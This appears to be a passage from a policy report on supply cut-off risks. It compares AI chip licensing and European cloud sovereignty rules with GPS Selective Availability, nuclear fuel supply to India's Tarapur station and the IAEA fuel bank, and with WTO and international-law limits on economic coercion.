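The European Commission had already proposed a different answer. On 3 June, nine days before the order, it presented a technology sovereignty package that included the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Governments would have to assess how sensitive their public services are, and buy cloud and AI services that meet one of four assurance levels, which Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises:

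| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The infrastructure is in the European Union |
| 2 | The provider demonstrates independence from countries outside the Union |
| 3 | The service meets criteria for European ownership, control and staff |
| 4 | The whole supply chain is transparent and under control, with no outside interference |

Putting the servers in Europe would not by itself have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order wherever its servers were. European ownership addresses the problem more directly, because a European company with its own model does not have to obey a letter from the US Commerce Department as Anthropic did. Europe can also adopt ownership rules without American consent.

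Chavez objects that a European service may still run on American chips, software and updates, so the United States could cut it off through those instead. He fears Europe will spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain benefit. The law firm CMS calls such rules "blunt – arguably ineffective" in *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that European governments also disagree about how much to spend. Christakis warns that refusing the best American models now would leave European defenders weaker.

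Chavez is right about supplies but understates the value of time. If a European company runs its own model on Nvidia chips it has already bought, an American export ban would stop its next order and perhaps its updates, but not its service. The company would have months or years to adapt, whereas Anthropic's customers had no time. Ownership is therefore most valuable while installed chips can't be controlled remotely. If the chips needed American licences to run, a service could meet the ownership test at level 3 and still stop within a month. Only level 4, which covers the supply chain, would deal with that danger, and Europe can't yet produce the necessary chips.

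American promises and European ownership could also support each other. A promise is hard to believe when the government making it can later withdraw it, as the history of supply threats suggests. A European alternative, even a smaller, worse one, would make a broken promise less harmful and give the United States a commercial reason to keep its word. The proposed act would let the Commission approve some providers from outside Europe, and Chavez suggests that binding American limits on cut-offs could help American companies qualify.

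### The assurance to the United Arab Emirates

The Trump administration has promised the United Arab Emirates, which is building large data centres, continued access to American chips as long as the Emirates keep to agreed security terms. The promise is part of an AI partnership between the two governments that includes audits and joint oversight, mainly to stop American technology from reaching others. After the partnership's first working-group meeting in the spring of 2026, officials called the promise "ironclad".

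The assurance is legally much weaker than it sounds. Chavez points out that it is neither a statute nor a general pledge against cut-offs. BIS can still refuse or revoke licences, and a new administration could abandon the promise without Congress. The United States could also justify a cut-off by accusing the Emirates of breaking the security terms. As Chavez describes it, the assurance concerns the supply of chips, so it might not protect installed chips if the United States later required licences to operate them.

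The promise still has political value because the administration has made it publicly more than once, and breaking it without a good reason would warn every other buyer. The Emirates were not among the five countries for which BIS began requiring licences in November 2026, though there is no evidence that the promise was the reason. The other part of that rule, which restricts services provided to Chinese companies, applies worldwide, including to data centres in the Emirates.

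## GPS: a control the United States gave up

An assurance like the one to the Emirates would be easier to believe if the United States also stopped building the means to break it. The United States did this with the Global Positioning System (GPS), the satellites that let a receiver calculate its position. Until May 2000, the American military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, a practice called Selective Availability (SA).

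### A deliberate error

A GPS receiver finds its position by timing radio signals from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 30 metres in a tenth of a millionth of a second, so an error that small in a satellite's clock can shift the calculated position by tens of metres. Selective Availability (SA) deliberately added such errors. According to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, the satellites altered their clock signals and the data they sent about their orbits, which caused errors of about 100 metres. Authorised users had a code that removed the errors, but other users could not quickly average them away because they kept changing.

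The United States intended Selective Availability (SA) to stop enemies from guiding weapons with an American signal. The military turned SA on in March 1990 and set it to zero that September for the war over Kuwait, when it was short of military receivers and many of its soldiers carried civilian ones. It restored the errors in the civilian signal in July 1991. The military could apply SA only to the whole world at once, as the government's web page *Selective Availability* explains, so American civilians and allies got the same poor signal as everyone else.

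The errors from Selective Availability stopped a few minutes after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May 2000. At a station in Kentucky, 95 percent of measured positions fell within 45 metres on 1 May and within 6.3 metres on 3 May, according to the National Geodetic Survey's results in *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*. The area a user had to search shrank by a factor of about 50 (45² / 6.3² ≈ 51). Most people had worse equipment than the station, and officials promised them accuracy to within 20 metres.

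### Commerce, jamming and Galileo

Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) gave two main reasons for ending Selective Availability (SA). An accurate signal would benefit transport safety, science and business around the world, and the military had shown that it could deny the signal in one region when national security required it. Clinton had promised in 1996 to end SA by 2006.

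The commercial reason for ending SA was strong. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) reported more than 4 million users and projected that the market would double to $16 billion in three years. Hans Binnendijk, who worked on the decision at the National Security Council, later called the commercial reason "by far the biggest", according to ADST's *The Un-Dithering Releasing Reliable GPS to the Public* (2020). SA was also losing its effect. A ground station at a known position could measure the error and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, so the government was paying both to add the error and to remove it. But companies had wanted a better signal for years, so commerce alone does not explain why the change came in 2000.

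The military explanation fits the date better. In the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000), Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, said the only condition for ending Selective Availability (SA) had been an ability to deny the signal to an enemy. The military began planning in December 1998, and the test that convinced Money came shortly before its report of February 2000. Clinton gave the order on 28 April. But the ability to jam the signal locally only removed the objection to ending SA and did not give anyone a reason to end it.

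Officials played down the third explanation, competition from Galileo, a planned European system. At the same briefing, the head of the weather and oceans agency said new foreign systems were "not really a driver". The Clinton Presidential Library (2026) later released the secret memo on which Clinton approved the change. In it, his advisers told him that acting then might influence the Europeans, who were deciding whether to go ahead, and wrote, "We hope to discourage Galileo's development." The head of NASA flew to a conference in Edinburgh to announce the news. Inside GNSS's *Deselecting Unavailability*, written by an editor who was there, calls the timing "hardly coincidental".

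But Clinton had made his promise in 1996, two years before the European Union decided to pursue Galileo. Most likely, the motive was commercial, local jamming made the change acceptable to the military, and Galileo gave the White House a reason to hurry. Binnendijk's recollection supports this order of importance, although he was speaking nine years later about a decision he was proud of.

The memo also quotes the defence secretary's view that SA had "minimal military utility". The United States gave up a control that its military hardly valued and could replace with a better one. It would probably be much less willing to give up the signing key for every AI chip abroad.

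### What the United States kept

Clinton ordered the Defense Department not to do anything that would prevent it from turning SA on again. His advisers wrote that removing the function would be costly and that it might be useful in the unlikely event of a sudden new threat. An earlier draft was looser and would have kept SA for any time when national interests were threatened. Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials repeated that they did not intend to use SA, but pointed out that GPS was still under the country's military command.

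The United States went further in 2007, when President Bush agreed to stop buying satellites that had the function. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) said this would remove an uncertainty that had worried users worldwide. Europe was developing Galileo by then, so the reassurance also made commercial sense.

The change applied to the next generation of satellites, GPS III, and satellites last a long time. In July 2026 the U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center's *GPS Constellation* listed 31 satellites in service, of which nine were GPS III. At least some of the other 22, all older models, presumably still carry SA. If the United States replaced two a year, it would replace the last of them in about 2037, 30 years after the decision. Removing a control from equipment takes as long as replacing the equipment, and the same would be true of adding a control to AI chips.

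The United States also kept its encrypted military signals, which it shares only with users it approves, and it can still jam the civilian signal in a war zone. As an example, Money said it could jam the signal in the Balkans without causing problems for people in Berlin or Athens. Jamming is useful in a war but poorly suited to a trade dispute, because it needs a transmitter within range of the target and everyone nearby notices the interference.

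### Europe builds its own system

Ending SA improved the signal but left the United States in control of it, and Europe went ahead with Galileo. In a note reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), the European Commission warned that without Galileo, Europe would lose its autonomy in defence within 20 to 30 years. It also complained that an American company would sell the encryption processor for military receivers only as part of complete receivers, at 10 to 50 times the price. President Chirac of France warned of "vassal status", according to The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*.

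The United States objected mainly to Galileo's frequencies. Europe planned to put Galileo's encrypted government service in the part of the radio spectrum that the United States wanted for a new military signal. The American military could not then have jammed the European service without jamming its own signal. AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) reported that the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers in December 2001 that the overlap would make it harder to deny navigation to an enemy.

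The Commission replied that encryption would keep enemies out, and suspected that the letter's real purpose was to protect an American monopoly. But the military worry was genuine, because local jamming had allowed the United States to give up SA. The argument continued after European ministers approved Galileo in March 2002. In July 2003, according to a leaked American cable in Scoop's *Galileo*, American officials told Italy that the overlap would put lives at risk in a war.

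The two sides settled in June 2004 with a largely technical solution. Both systems use a band centred on 1,575.42 megahertz (MHz), and the new American military signal puts most of its power about 10 MHz to either side of the centre. EUR-Lex's *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (2011) places Galileo's government service about 15 MHz from the centre and its open service about 1 MHz from it. American forces can therefore jam Galileo's open service on a battlefield with little interference to their own military signal.

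Each side also promised not to "unduly disrupt or degrade" civilian signals, and not to restrict access to its open service except for reasons of national security. The text is a weak legal restraint on a cut-off, because the exception is wide, the parties can settle disputes only by consultation, and either can leave on a year's notice. Europe is protected mainly by having its own satellites. The Commission had complained in 2002 that the Americans were avoiding talks until they knew whether Galileo would go ahead, and the United States reached a settlement only after Europe had committed itself to Galileo.

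### Russia, China and India

The Soviet Union developed GLONASS, now Russia's system, as a military counterpart to GPS rather than in response to dependence on it, and launched the first satellites in 1982. The system had decayed badly by 2000, when Russia was too poor to replace failed satellites, but Russia restored worldwide coverage in 2011.

Chinese engineers proposed a two-satellite navigation system in the 1980s, and China approved the BeiDou programme in 1994. It launched the first satellite in 2000 and completed a worldwide system in 2020. A popular story traces the programme to March 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and some supposedly went astray because the United States had interfered with GPS. The story is weakly supported and depends on later Chinese recollections. Selective Availability (SA), the deliberate degrading of the civilian GPS signal, could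 not have been the method, because it had no regional setting and was already on. American forces might have jammed the signal locally, but the test that satisfied the Pentagon that they could do so was almost four years away. Even if the story is true, the incident could only have given an existing programme more urgency.

The Indian story is more plausible, though people often tell it wrongly. During the Kargil conflict with Pakistan in 1999, India reportedly asked the United States for precise GPS data on the mountains where it was fighting, and the United States refused. This would have been a normal refusal to share military accuracy, which only approved partners received, rather than a cut-off. Selective Availability could not have singled out Kargil. India approved its regional system, now called NavIC, in 2006. The seven-year gap suggests that the refusal, if it happened, was one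 of several reasons for building it. NavIC covers India and its surroundings, and repeated atomic clock failures have weakened it, which shows that independence can mean a less reliable service.

The United States openly degraded the civilian GPS signal every day through most of the 1990s. Anyone in Beijing or Delhi with a receiver could see the result, so neither China nor India needed a dramatic incident to recognize the danger of relying on GPS.

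Other satellite navigation systems have reduced American power even over countries that own no satellites. An ordinary phone now combines signals from several systems, so its owner might barely notice the loss of GPS. The theory of substitution predicts this effect, which is unusually strong here because the signals are free and a receiver can use them all at once. A company moving from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, by contrast, has to buy new machines and adapt its software.

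### Measuring a signal and inspecting a chip

Other countries could check for themselves that SA was off, as Clinton had announced. A station whose exact position is known can measure the error in GPS by comparing that position with the one GPS gives. On 2 May 2000, stations in Wuhan, China, and Krasnoyarsk, Russia, recorded the errors from SA disappearing within a minute or two, at the same time as stations in Kentucky and Antarctica. If the United States turned SA on again, surveyors everywhere would know almost at once.

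These measurements show that SA is off, but not that a satellite lacks the function, so foreign governments have to trust the United States that it left SA out of GPS III. The risk is tolerable because turning SA on would harm American users too, and foreign users could rely on Galileo or BeiDou instead.

The owner of an AI chip has no such test. A chip with a dormant off-switch performs exactly like one without until somebody uses the switch, so measuring its speed would not reveal the switch. Taking chips apart helps only a little, because they have too many transistors to check easily, close inspection usually destroys the sample, and the maker can change the firmware of the remaining chips with the next update.

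The GPS signal was also the same for everyone, so an accurate reading in Kentucky was evidence that the signal was accurate in Wuhan. But a state that controls licensed chips could stop them in one country alone, so tests in Kentucky would not show what might happen to a data centre in Malaysia. Chavez calls GPS a "much more limited" precedent for restraint because partners now fear losing cloud and AI services. Buyers would also find it very hard to check even a sincere American promise to leave an off-switch out of the chips.

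## Nuclear fuel: supply guarantees and the treaties behind them

The American promise not to degrade GPS rested mostly on presidential policy. Governments that sell nuclear fuel have made more formal promises. They have signed treaties and supply agreements, assigned an international agency to inspect reactors, and funded a fuel reserve for buyers whose suppliers cut them off. Yet the United States stopped supplying an Indian power station that it had agreed to fuel for 30 years.

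### Why few countries make reactor fuel

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily enough to keep a reactor running. Most reactors need 3 to 5 percent, so enrichment plants raise the share, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. The plants are expensive and their owners guard the technology closely. Russia, China, the United States and a few European countries do nearly all the world's commercial enrichment.

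Plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also make material for weapons (The Diplomat, 2019). A bomb typically needs uranium enriched to about 90 percent, but roughly two-thirds of the work goes into getting from natural uranium to 4 percent, a typical level for reactor fuel. A country that can fuel its own reactors is therefore technically close to making a bomb. This gives the countries that enrich uranium a security reason, as well as a commercial one, to sell fuel and discourage others from building plants.

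### The treaty and the suppliers' rules

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. In Article I they promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help other countries make them. The other members promise in Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

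In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy. All members must help to exchange equipment, materials and scientific information for that purpose, according to the summary in *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Attorney General of Bhutan, 2011). But Article IV does not oblige any particular country to sell fuel to another, so a buyer still needs a supply agreement, and the seller can attach conditions.

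Sellers tightened their conditions after India, which has never joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978, according to its *What are the NSG Guidelines?*. In the early 1990s the group adopted a much stricter rule, under which a country outside the five could make significant new purchases only if it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, including those it had developed itself. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* lists two exceptions, for contracts dating from 3 April 1992 or earlier and for supplies essential to the safety of an existing plant.

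The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 participating governments, and its rules are not legally binding, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The rules still make it harder for a buyer to find another seller, because members should not make a sale that another member has refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. Japan had no such arrangement with other suppliers in 2019, when South Korea turned to them for its chemicals.

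In a document that the IAEA published, the group argues that its guidelines help trade by letting suppliers share peaceful technology without spreading weapons. That is true for buyers who meet the conditions, but the suppliers wrote those conditions, and a treaty member that had relied on Article IV had no vote on them.

### The agreement to fuel Tarapur

In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel two General Electric reactors at a power station in Tarapur, north of Bombay. For 30 years the United States would sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed, up to a total of 14,500 kg of uranium-235, and India would use no other enriched uranium there (IAEA, *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement*, 1971).

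These terms ruled out the two usual defences of a dependent state, a second supplier and a large stockpile. India could hold only enough American uranium to fill the reactors, plus whatever extra both governments thought necessary for continuous operation. The limit on stocks was sensible, since somebody might divert stored uranium. India also had a reason to accept a single supplier, because it could then maintain that the inspections came with the American fuel and avoid conceding that a country had to accept them merely for buying foreign equipment.

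According to a U.S. Senate hearing (1980), India made the device it exploded in 1974 using a Canadian research reactor and American heavy water, a liquid that helps such a reactor run on natural uranium. The device did not contain material from Tarapur. India called the explosion peaceful, but the United States had told it four years earlier that American materials were not to go into any nuclear explosive.

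Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed in March 1978. After a two-year grace period, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency that licenses nuclear exports, had to refuse fuel to countries like India unless all their nuclear facilities were under safeguards. The president could overrule the commission, and Congress could then overrule the president.

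The 1963 agreement contained no such condition. Inspectors already had access to Tarapur, but India would now lose the station's fuel unless it also let them into the facilities where it could make weapons material.

### How the supply stopped

Within weeks of the new law, the commission split 2–2 over a shipment of 7,638 kg of uranium, and Carter authorised the export himself, according to The American Presidency Project's *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*. The commission refused two more licences in May 1980, but Carter overruled it in June and authorised 39,718 kg.

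President Carter (1980), in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, argued that withholding the fuel would set back the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. India might say that the United States had broken the agreement and consider itself free to reprocess the used American fuel to extract its plutonium. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, testified at the Senate hearing that this fuel contained more than 1,000 kg of plutonium and called it "a kind of hostage". India's used fuel therefore gave it some power over its supplier.

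Opponents of the shipments also had a serious case. Senator John Glenn, who chaired the hearing, thought the United States could hardly refuse fuel to any other country if it made an exception for India. The House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 against the shipments. The Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow them, which was enough because both chambers had to object to block them, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

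Only one of the two shipments had arrived by April 1981, when India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, described the talks to parliament (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement*, 1981). India had asked for an assurance of uninterrupted supplies. The United States formally replied that the agreement made such an assurance unnecessary, but informally told India not to expect much more fuel. American officials later said their laws prevented further shipments and suggested ending the agreement amicably.

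Rao replied that a 1978 law could not change a 1963 agreement that had the force of a treaty. The wording partly supports him. The agreement makes exports of American equipment subject to American laws and licensing rules, but the clause on fuel has no such condition. In Rao's account, the American officials relied on later decisions by Congress, not on any breach by India.

Domestic law overrode an international promise even though the president had wanted to keep it. A dependent state therefore has to ask who besides the government that signed the agreement can block a delivery, and whether a later legislature could add conditions. The American officials who call their promise of chips to the United Arab Emirates "ironclad" cannot bind a future Congress either.

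### France takes over

In July 1982 the United States proposed that France supply the fuel instead and that the rest of the 1963 agreement remain in place. The Rajya Sabha's *Recent visit of Prime Minister to United States of America and Japan* (1982) records Rao announcing the arrangement that August. India and the United States still disagreed about whether India could reprocess the used fuel without American consent.

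France then asked for safeguards to continue after the agreement expired in 1993, and India refused. The delay was becoming a problem for India. The Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982) records a member of parliament saying in October that the station was running at 40 to 50 percent of capacity. Running at lower power would have made the remaining fuel last longer. *Making A Mess*, an Indian newspaper editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, described the need for fuel as urgent.

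French fuel arrived in May 1983, about two and a half years after the last American delivery. That summer the United States promised to provide safety-related parts if India could not get them elsewhere, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Shultz pledges India parts for A-unit if it needs them* (1983). The American government did not want to be responsible for an accident, even though it had stopped supplying fuel.

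Changing suppliers did not clearly free India from American control. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984) argued that France was acting on behalf of the United States, which could still suspend deliveries if India broke the agreement. France supplied fuel to Tarapur for ten years. According to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993), France announced that year that it would stop when the agreement expired in October. It indicated that it might continue if India joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India had kept the station running, but France was now making much the same demand as the United States had.

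India again refused. It planned to run Tarapur on fuel containing plutonium from its own used fuel, and later bought enriched uranium from China and Russia. In 1998 it openly tested nuclear weapons. The suppliers eventually relaxed their conditions. A 2006 American law let the president waive several requirements for India, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* explains. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule on safeguards.

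The restrictions had still limited India's nuclear power output. World Nuclear News' *India's first large uranium deal* reported that a uranium shortage had kept the country's reactors below full capacity. The restrictions may also have discouraged other countries from following India, which was Glenn's main concern. But thirty years of pressure did not make India open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors.

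India insisted on different terms when it returned to the market. Its new safeguards agreement with the IAEA refers to suppliers in several countries and a strategic reserve covering the lifetime of its reactors, both defences it had given up in 1963. According to Chellaney's *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), the United States kept the right to suspend fuel supplies.

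### The fuel banks

Governments have also tried to protect buyers by storing fuel outside the supplier's control. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved a fuel bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered to host it the following year. The bank opened in October 2019 at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan. According to The Astana Times' *IAEA LEU Bank in Kazakhstan receives first shipment, becomes operational*, the Kazakh foreign ministry said the reserve was for countries whose normal supplies had stopped "for political motives".

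The bank contains 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in 60 steel cylinders. Jawerth, in *Fully Stocked and Operational*, says this is typically enough to fill a 1,000-megawatt reactor once or refuel it three times. If each refuelling lasted a year, the stock would run one such reactor for three years, but a country with six would use it up in six months. Donors including the United States, the European Union, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates pledged $150 million to set up the bank and run it until 2036.

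A country can buy uranium from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have cut off its supply and it cannot buy fuel anywhere else. It must also have safeguards on all its nuclear material, and the IAEA's board must not be considering any problem with those safeguards. The IAEA charges for the uranium because the bank must not distort the commercial market.

India could not have used such a bank to keep Tarapur fueled, because it refused to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. The bank protects a country that has followed the safeguards rules but is in a dispute with its supplier about something else. Even that country might have difficulty getting fuel if other governments brought a complaint about it to the board around the time of its request.

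The bank also removes only one chokepoint. It stores uranium as a chemical compound, which a factory still has to turn into fuel designed for the buyer's reactor. Kazakhstan has no ocean port, so the IAEA negotiated transit agreements with Russia and China, and a shipment still depends on their cooperation.

The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that no country had yet asked the bank for fuel. Like insurance, the bank may still reassure buyers even if they never use it, and a supplier has less reason to threaten a country that could replace the fuel. But nobody has yet tested whether the IAEA would release the fuel quickly during a serious dispute.

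Russia set up a separate, larger reserve of 120 tonnes at Angarsk in Siberia, with the IAEA's approval. Because it is on Russian territory, it offers better protection against an American or European cut-off than against a Russian one. Britain proposed guaranteeing that it would not interrupt commercial enrichment contracts. Such a guarantee costs much less than a stockpile, but the buyer has to rely on the supplier's word, as India did.

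### Why developing countries were suspicious

Many developing countries feared, with some reason, that guaranteed fuel would become an argument against letting them enrich uranium themselves. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse enrichment technology to any country without a full-scale working plant, while ensuring that countries which gave up enrichment could buy fuel. That rule would have made permanent the commercial advantage of countries that already had such plants.

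The treaty already treated its members unequally. M. R. Srinivasan, a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, told Down To Earth in 1993 that nuclear powers had tried to obstruct even "genuinely peaceful strategies" in developing countries. Iran bought a stake in a French enrichment plant in the 1970s but received no fuel from it after the 1979 revolution. It later cited this as a reason to enrich at home, though it had other motives as well.

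When the IAEA's board voted on the Russian reserve in November 2009, eight members opposed it, including Brazil, Egypt, Malaysia and South Africa. A year later nobody voted against the IAEA's own bank, though six members abstained. The second plan was probably easier to accept because an international agency would own the bank and because countries were assured that using it would not affect their right to develop nuclear technology. Some buyers will evidently accept shared control of a supply if they keep the option of replacing it.

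### Fuel stocks and operating licences

The table shows how long a reactor could run at full power if its supplier cut it off just after a refuelling, compared with AI chips that need a 30-day operating licence. This assumes that the reactor replaces a third of its fuel once a year and that somebody can turn the bank's uranium into finished fuel in time.

| What the country has when supplies stop | Time until shutdown |
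|---|---|
| A reactor that has just refuelled | 1 year |
| The same reactor and fuel for one more refuelling | 2 years |
| The same reactor, the spare fuel and the whole IAEA reserve | 5 years |
| AI chips whose licences have all just been renewed | 30 days |

India went about two and a half years between its last American fuel delivery and its first French one. A country using AI hardware on 30-day licences would have needed about 30 renewals in that time.

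Storing fuel works because uranium does not expire and its owner can use it without anyone's permission. A short licence normally expires whether or not the chip has done any work. The provider could issue several years' licences in advance for the buyer to store like fuel, but it would then be unable to stop a smuggled chip until they ran out, which would defeat much of the purpose. A supplier that wants to keep control therefore has to keep the buyer's reserves small, as the United States did in 1963 when it limited India's stock of uranium.

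Fuel is also easier to replace than a chip licence. French uranium worked in American-made reactors, but France could not sign a licence for an American chip without the right key. Used nuclear fuel also contains plutonium, which a buyer could use to bargain with its supplier, and AI chips leave behind nothing similar.

The IAEA's powers are also very different from those of a licensing authority, since its inspectors cannot switch off a reactor. India's later safeguards agreement, reproduced in *Official Text of India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Part II* (Chellaney, 2008), forbids them to operate a facility or direct its staff. Under the 1971 agreement for Tarapur, the IAEA's board had to ask a government to correct a violation and give it reasonable time to do so before taking further measures. The reactor could keep running while diplomats argued about the evidence.

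Ansari notes that several proposals for governing AI chips use the treaty and the IAEA as models. Unlike the IAEA, a body that held licensing keys could stop the equipment on the day it suspected a violation. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An agency able to shut down North Korea's reactor might have prevented the test, but few governments would have let in inspectors who could turn off their electricity.

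## What international law says about cut-offs and hidden controls

International law leaves governments fairly free to stop selling a product to another country. Disabling equipment that the other country has already bought is harder to justify, but no international court has decided a case about that. A state that depends on the equipment would also be unlikely to get a judgment before its chips stopped working.

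### China's complaint about American chip controls

On 12 December 2022, China opened case DS615 against the United States at the World Trade Organization (WTO) over controls that BIS had introduced that October on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment.

China relied mainly on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's central treaty on goods. The US Trade Representative's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the articles China invoked. Article I requires a member to treat all other members alike, and Article XI generally forbids export bans and restrictive export licences. A licence requirement aimed at one country appears to conflict with both. China also cited Article X, on publishing trade rules and applying them fairly, and WTO agreements on investment, patents and services.

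China complained that the United States was stretching the idea of national security too far (Kanth, *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*, 2022). The United States answered that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for questions of national security (TechNode, *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions*, 2022).

Little has happened in the case since. WTO rules let a complainant request a panel of adjudicators after 60 days of talks, so China could have requested one from February 2023. USTR lists the case as pending and records no panel. The last documents it lists are replies to Taiwan and Russia, which had asked to join the talks. Taiwan had noted that its companies earned 26 percent of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021, according to USTR.

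China may have seen little point in going further, given how the United States had responded to earlier rulings. It also has its own export controls to defend. In 2014 the United States, the European Union and Japan won a WTO case against Chinese export quotas on rare earths, and China dropped the quotas the following year. Its 2025 rare-earth licences could face a similar complaint, and China might then want to invoke the security exception itself.

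### The security exception

GATT's Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in three situations: when the action relates to nuclear materials, when it relates to trade in arms or in other goods to supply a military establishment directly or indirectly, and when it is taken in time of war or another "emergency in international relations".

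The dispute is about the words "it considers". The United States says they leave the whole question to the member that acts. On a narrower reading, the member decides what is necessary, but a panel decides whether one of the three situations exists.

No panel had interpreted the article before 2019, partly because governments had avoided relying on it in formal disputes. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 remark that "trade policy is national security policy". If a government can describe almost any trade restriction as a security measure, an exception with no outside check would let it avoid its other obligations under the treaty.

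The first ruling came after Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and other countries. Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019) explains that the panel rejected Russia's argument that nobody could review its security claim. The panel then ruled in Russia's favor, finding that the conflict with Ukraine since 2014 was plainly an emergency in international relations and that the restrictions were a plausible response to it.

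The United States lost on both points over its 2018 tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium. It had called the imports a threat to national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey challenged the tariffs at the WTO. On 9 December 2022, three days before China opened DS615, the panels held that a worldwide glut of steel was not the kind of emergency required. Later that month, another panel, in a case about labels on goods from Hong Kong, said that an emergency meant a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between countries.

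The American defence would be stronger for chips than for steel. Armed forces use advanced chips, so the United States could rely on the clause about supplying a military establishment as well as the one about emergencies. It would find it much harder to defend cutting off Dutch hospitals during a tax dispute. The exception, as the panels read it, therefore gives allies better legal protection than it gives rivals.

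Winning before a WTO panel would not end the dispute, however, because the losing side can block the ruling indefinitely by appealing. A panel's report has no binding force while an appeal is pending, and the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. It needs three members to hear a case and has none, because the United States has blocked new appointments for years. The United States appealed the steel rulings to this body in January 2023. The European Union, China and other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration instead, but the United States has not.

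The WTO's dispute system was slow even when it worked. More than four and a half years passed between the first steel tariffs and the panels' reports, far longer than a 30-day operating licence would last. WTO rulings also normally require a government only to change its measure in future, not to compensate anyone for past harm.

It is also uncertain whether GATT would cover a refusal to renew an operating licence. Article XI deals with restrictions on exporting a product, and the chip would have left the United States long before the refusal. A dependent state could argue that the renewal is part of what it bought. It could also argue that the refusal restricts a service, but services fall under another agreement, in which each country's commitments differ.

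### When economic pressure breaks the law

A general rule of international law, separate from trade treaties, forbids states to intervene in each other's affairs. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court for disputes between states, considered how this rule applies to economic pressure in Nicaragua v. United States (1986). The case was mainly about American support for armed rebels and the mining of Nicaragua's harbours, but the United States had also ended aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut its quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 percent in 1983 and banned all trade with the country in May 1985.

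The court said that intervention is unlawful when a state coerces another over matters the other may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. But it found that the American economic measures did not break this rule, and gave almost no reasons. It also said that a state may stop trading with another when it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it to continue.

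Nicaragua had such a treaty, a commercial one signed with the United States in 1956, and the court held by 12 votes to 3 that the trade ban violated it. The treaty also had a security exception, but without the words "it considers", so the judges decided for themselves whether the ban was necessary and concluded that it was not. By then the United States had stopped taking part in the case and had given notice to end the treaty. It never paid compensation.

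Iran brought a case under a similar treaty in 2018, after the United States reimposed sanctions. The court ordered the United States to allow medicines, food, and the spare parts, repairs and inspections that civil aircraft need to fly safely. The American government announced the same day that it was leaving the treaty. The order is still the closest thing to a ruling on withheld service, because the judges treated support for aircraft Iran already had as urgent in its own right.

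The best legal protection for a government's AI chips would be a treaty that explicitly covers updates and licence renewals, leaves the words "it considers" out of any security exception, and requires long notice before either side can withdraw. General promises, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's on peaceful nuclear energy, are less useful.

Some governments argue for a stricter general rule, often citing a 1970 UN General Assembly declaration that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into giving up the exercise of its sovereign rights. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) describes that rule as binding customary law. Under the regulation, pressure becomes unlawful only above a threshold that depends on its aims and means, and officials should consider whether the state applying it has a legitimate cause, such as peace or human rights.

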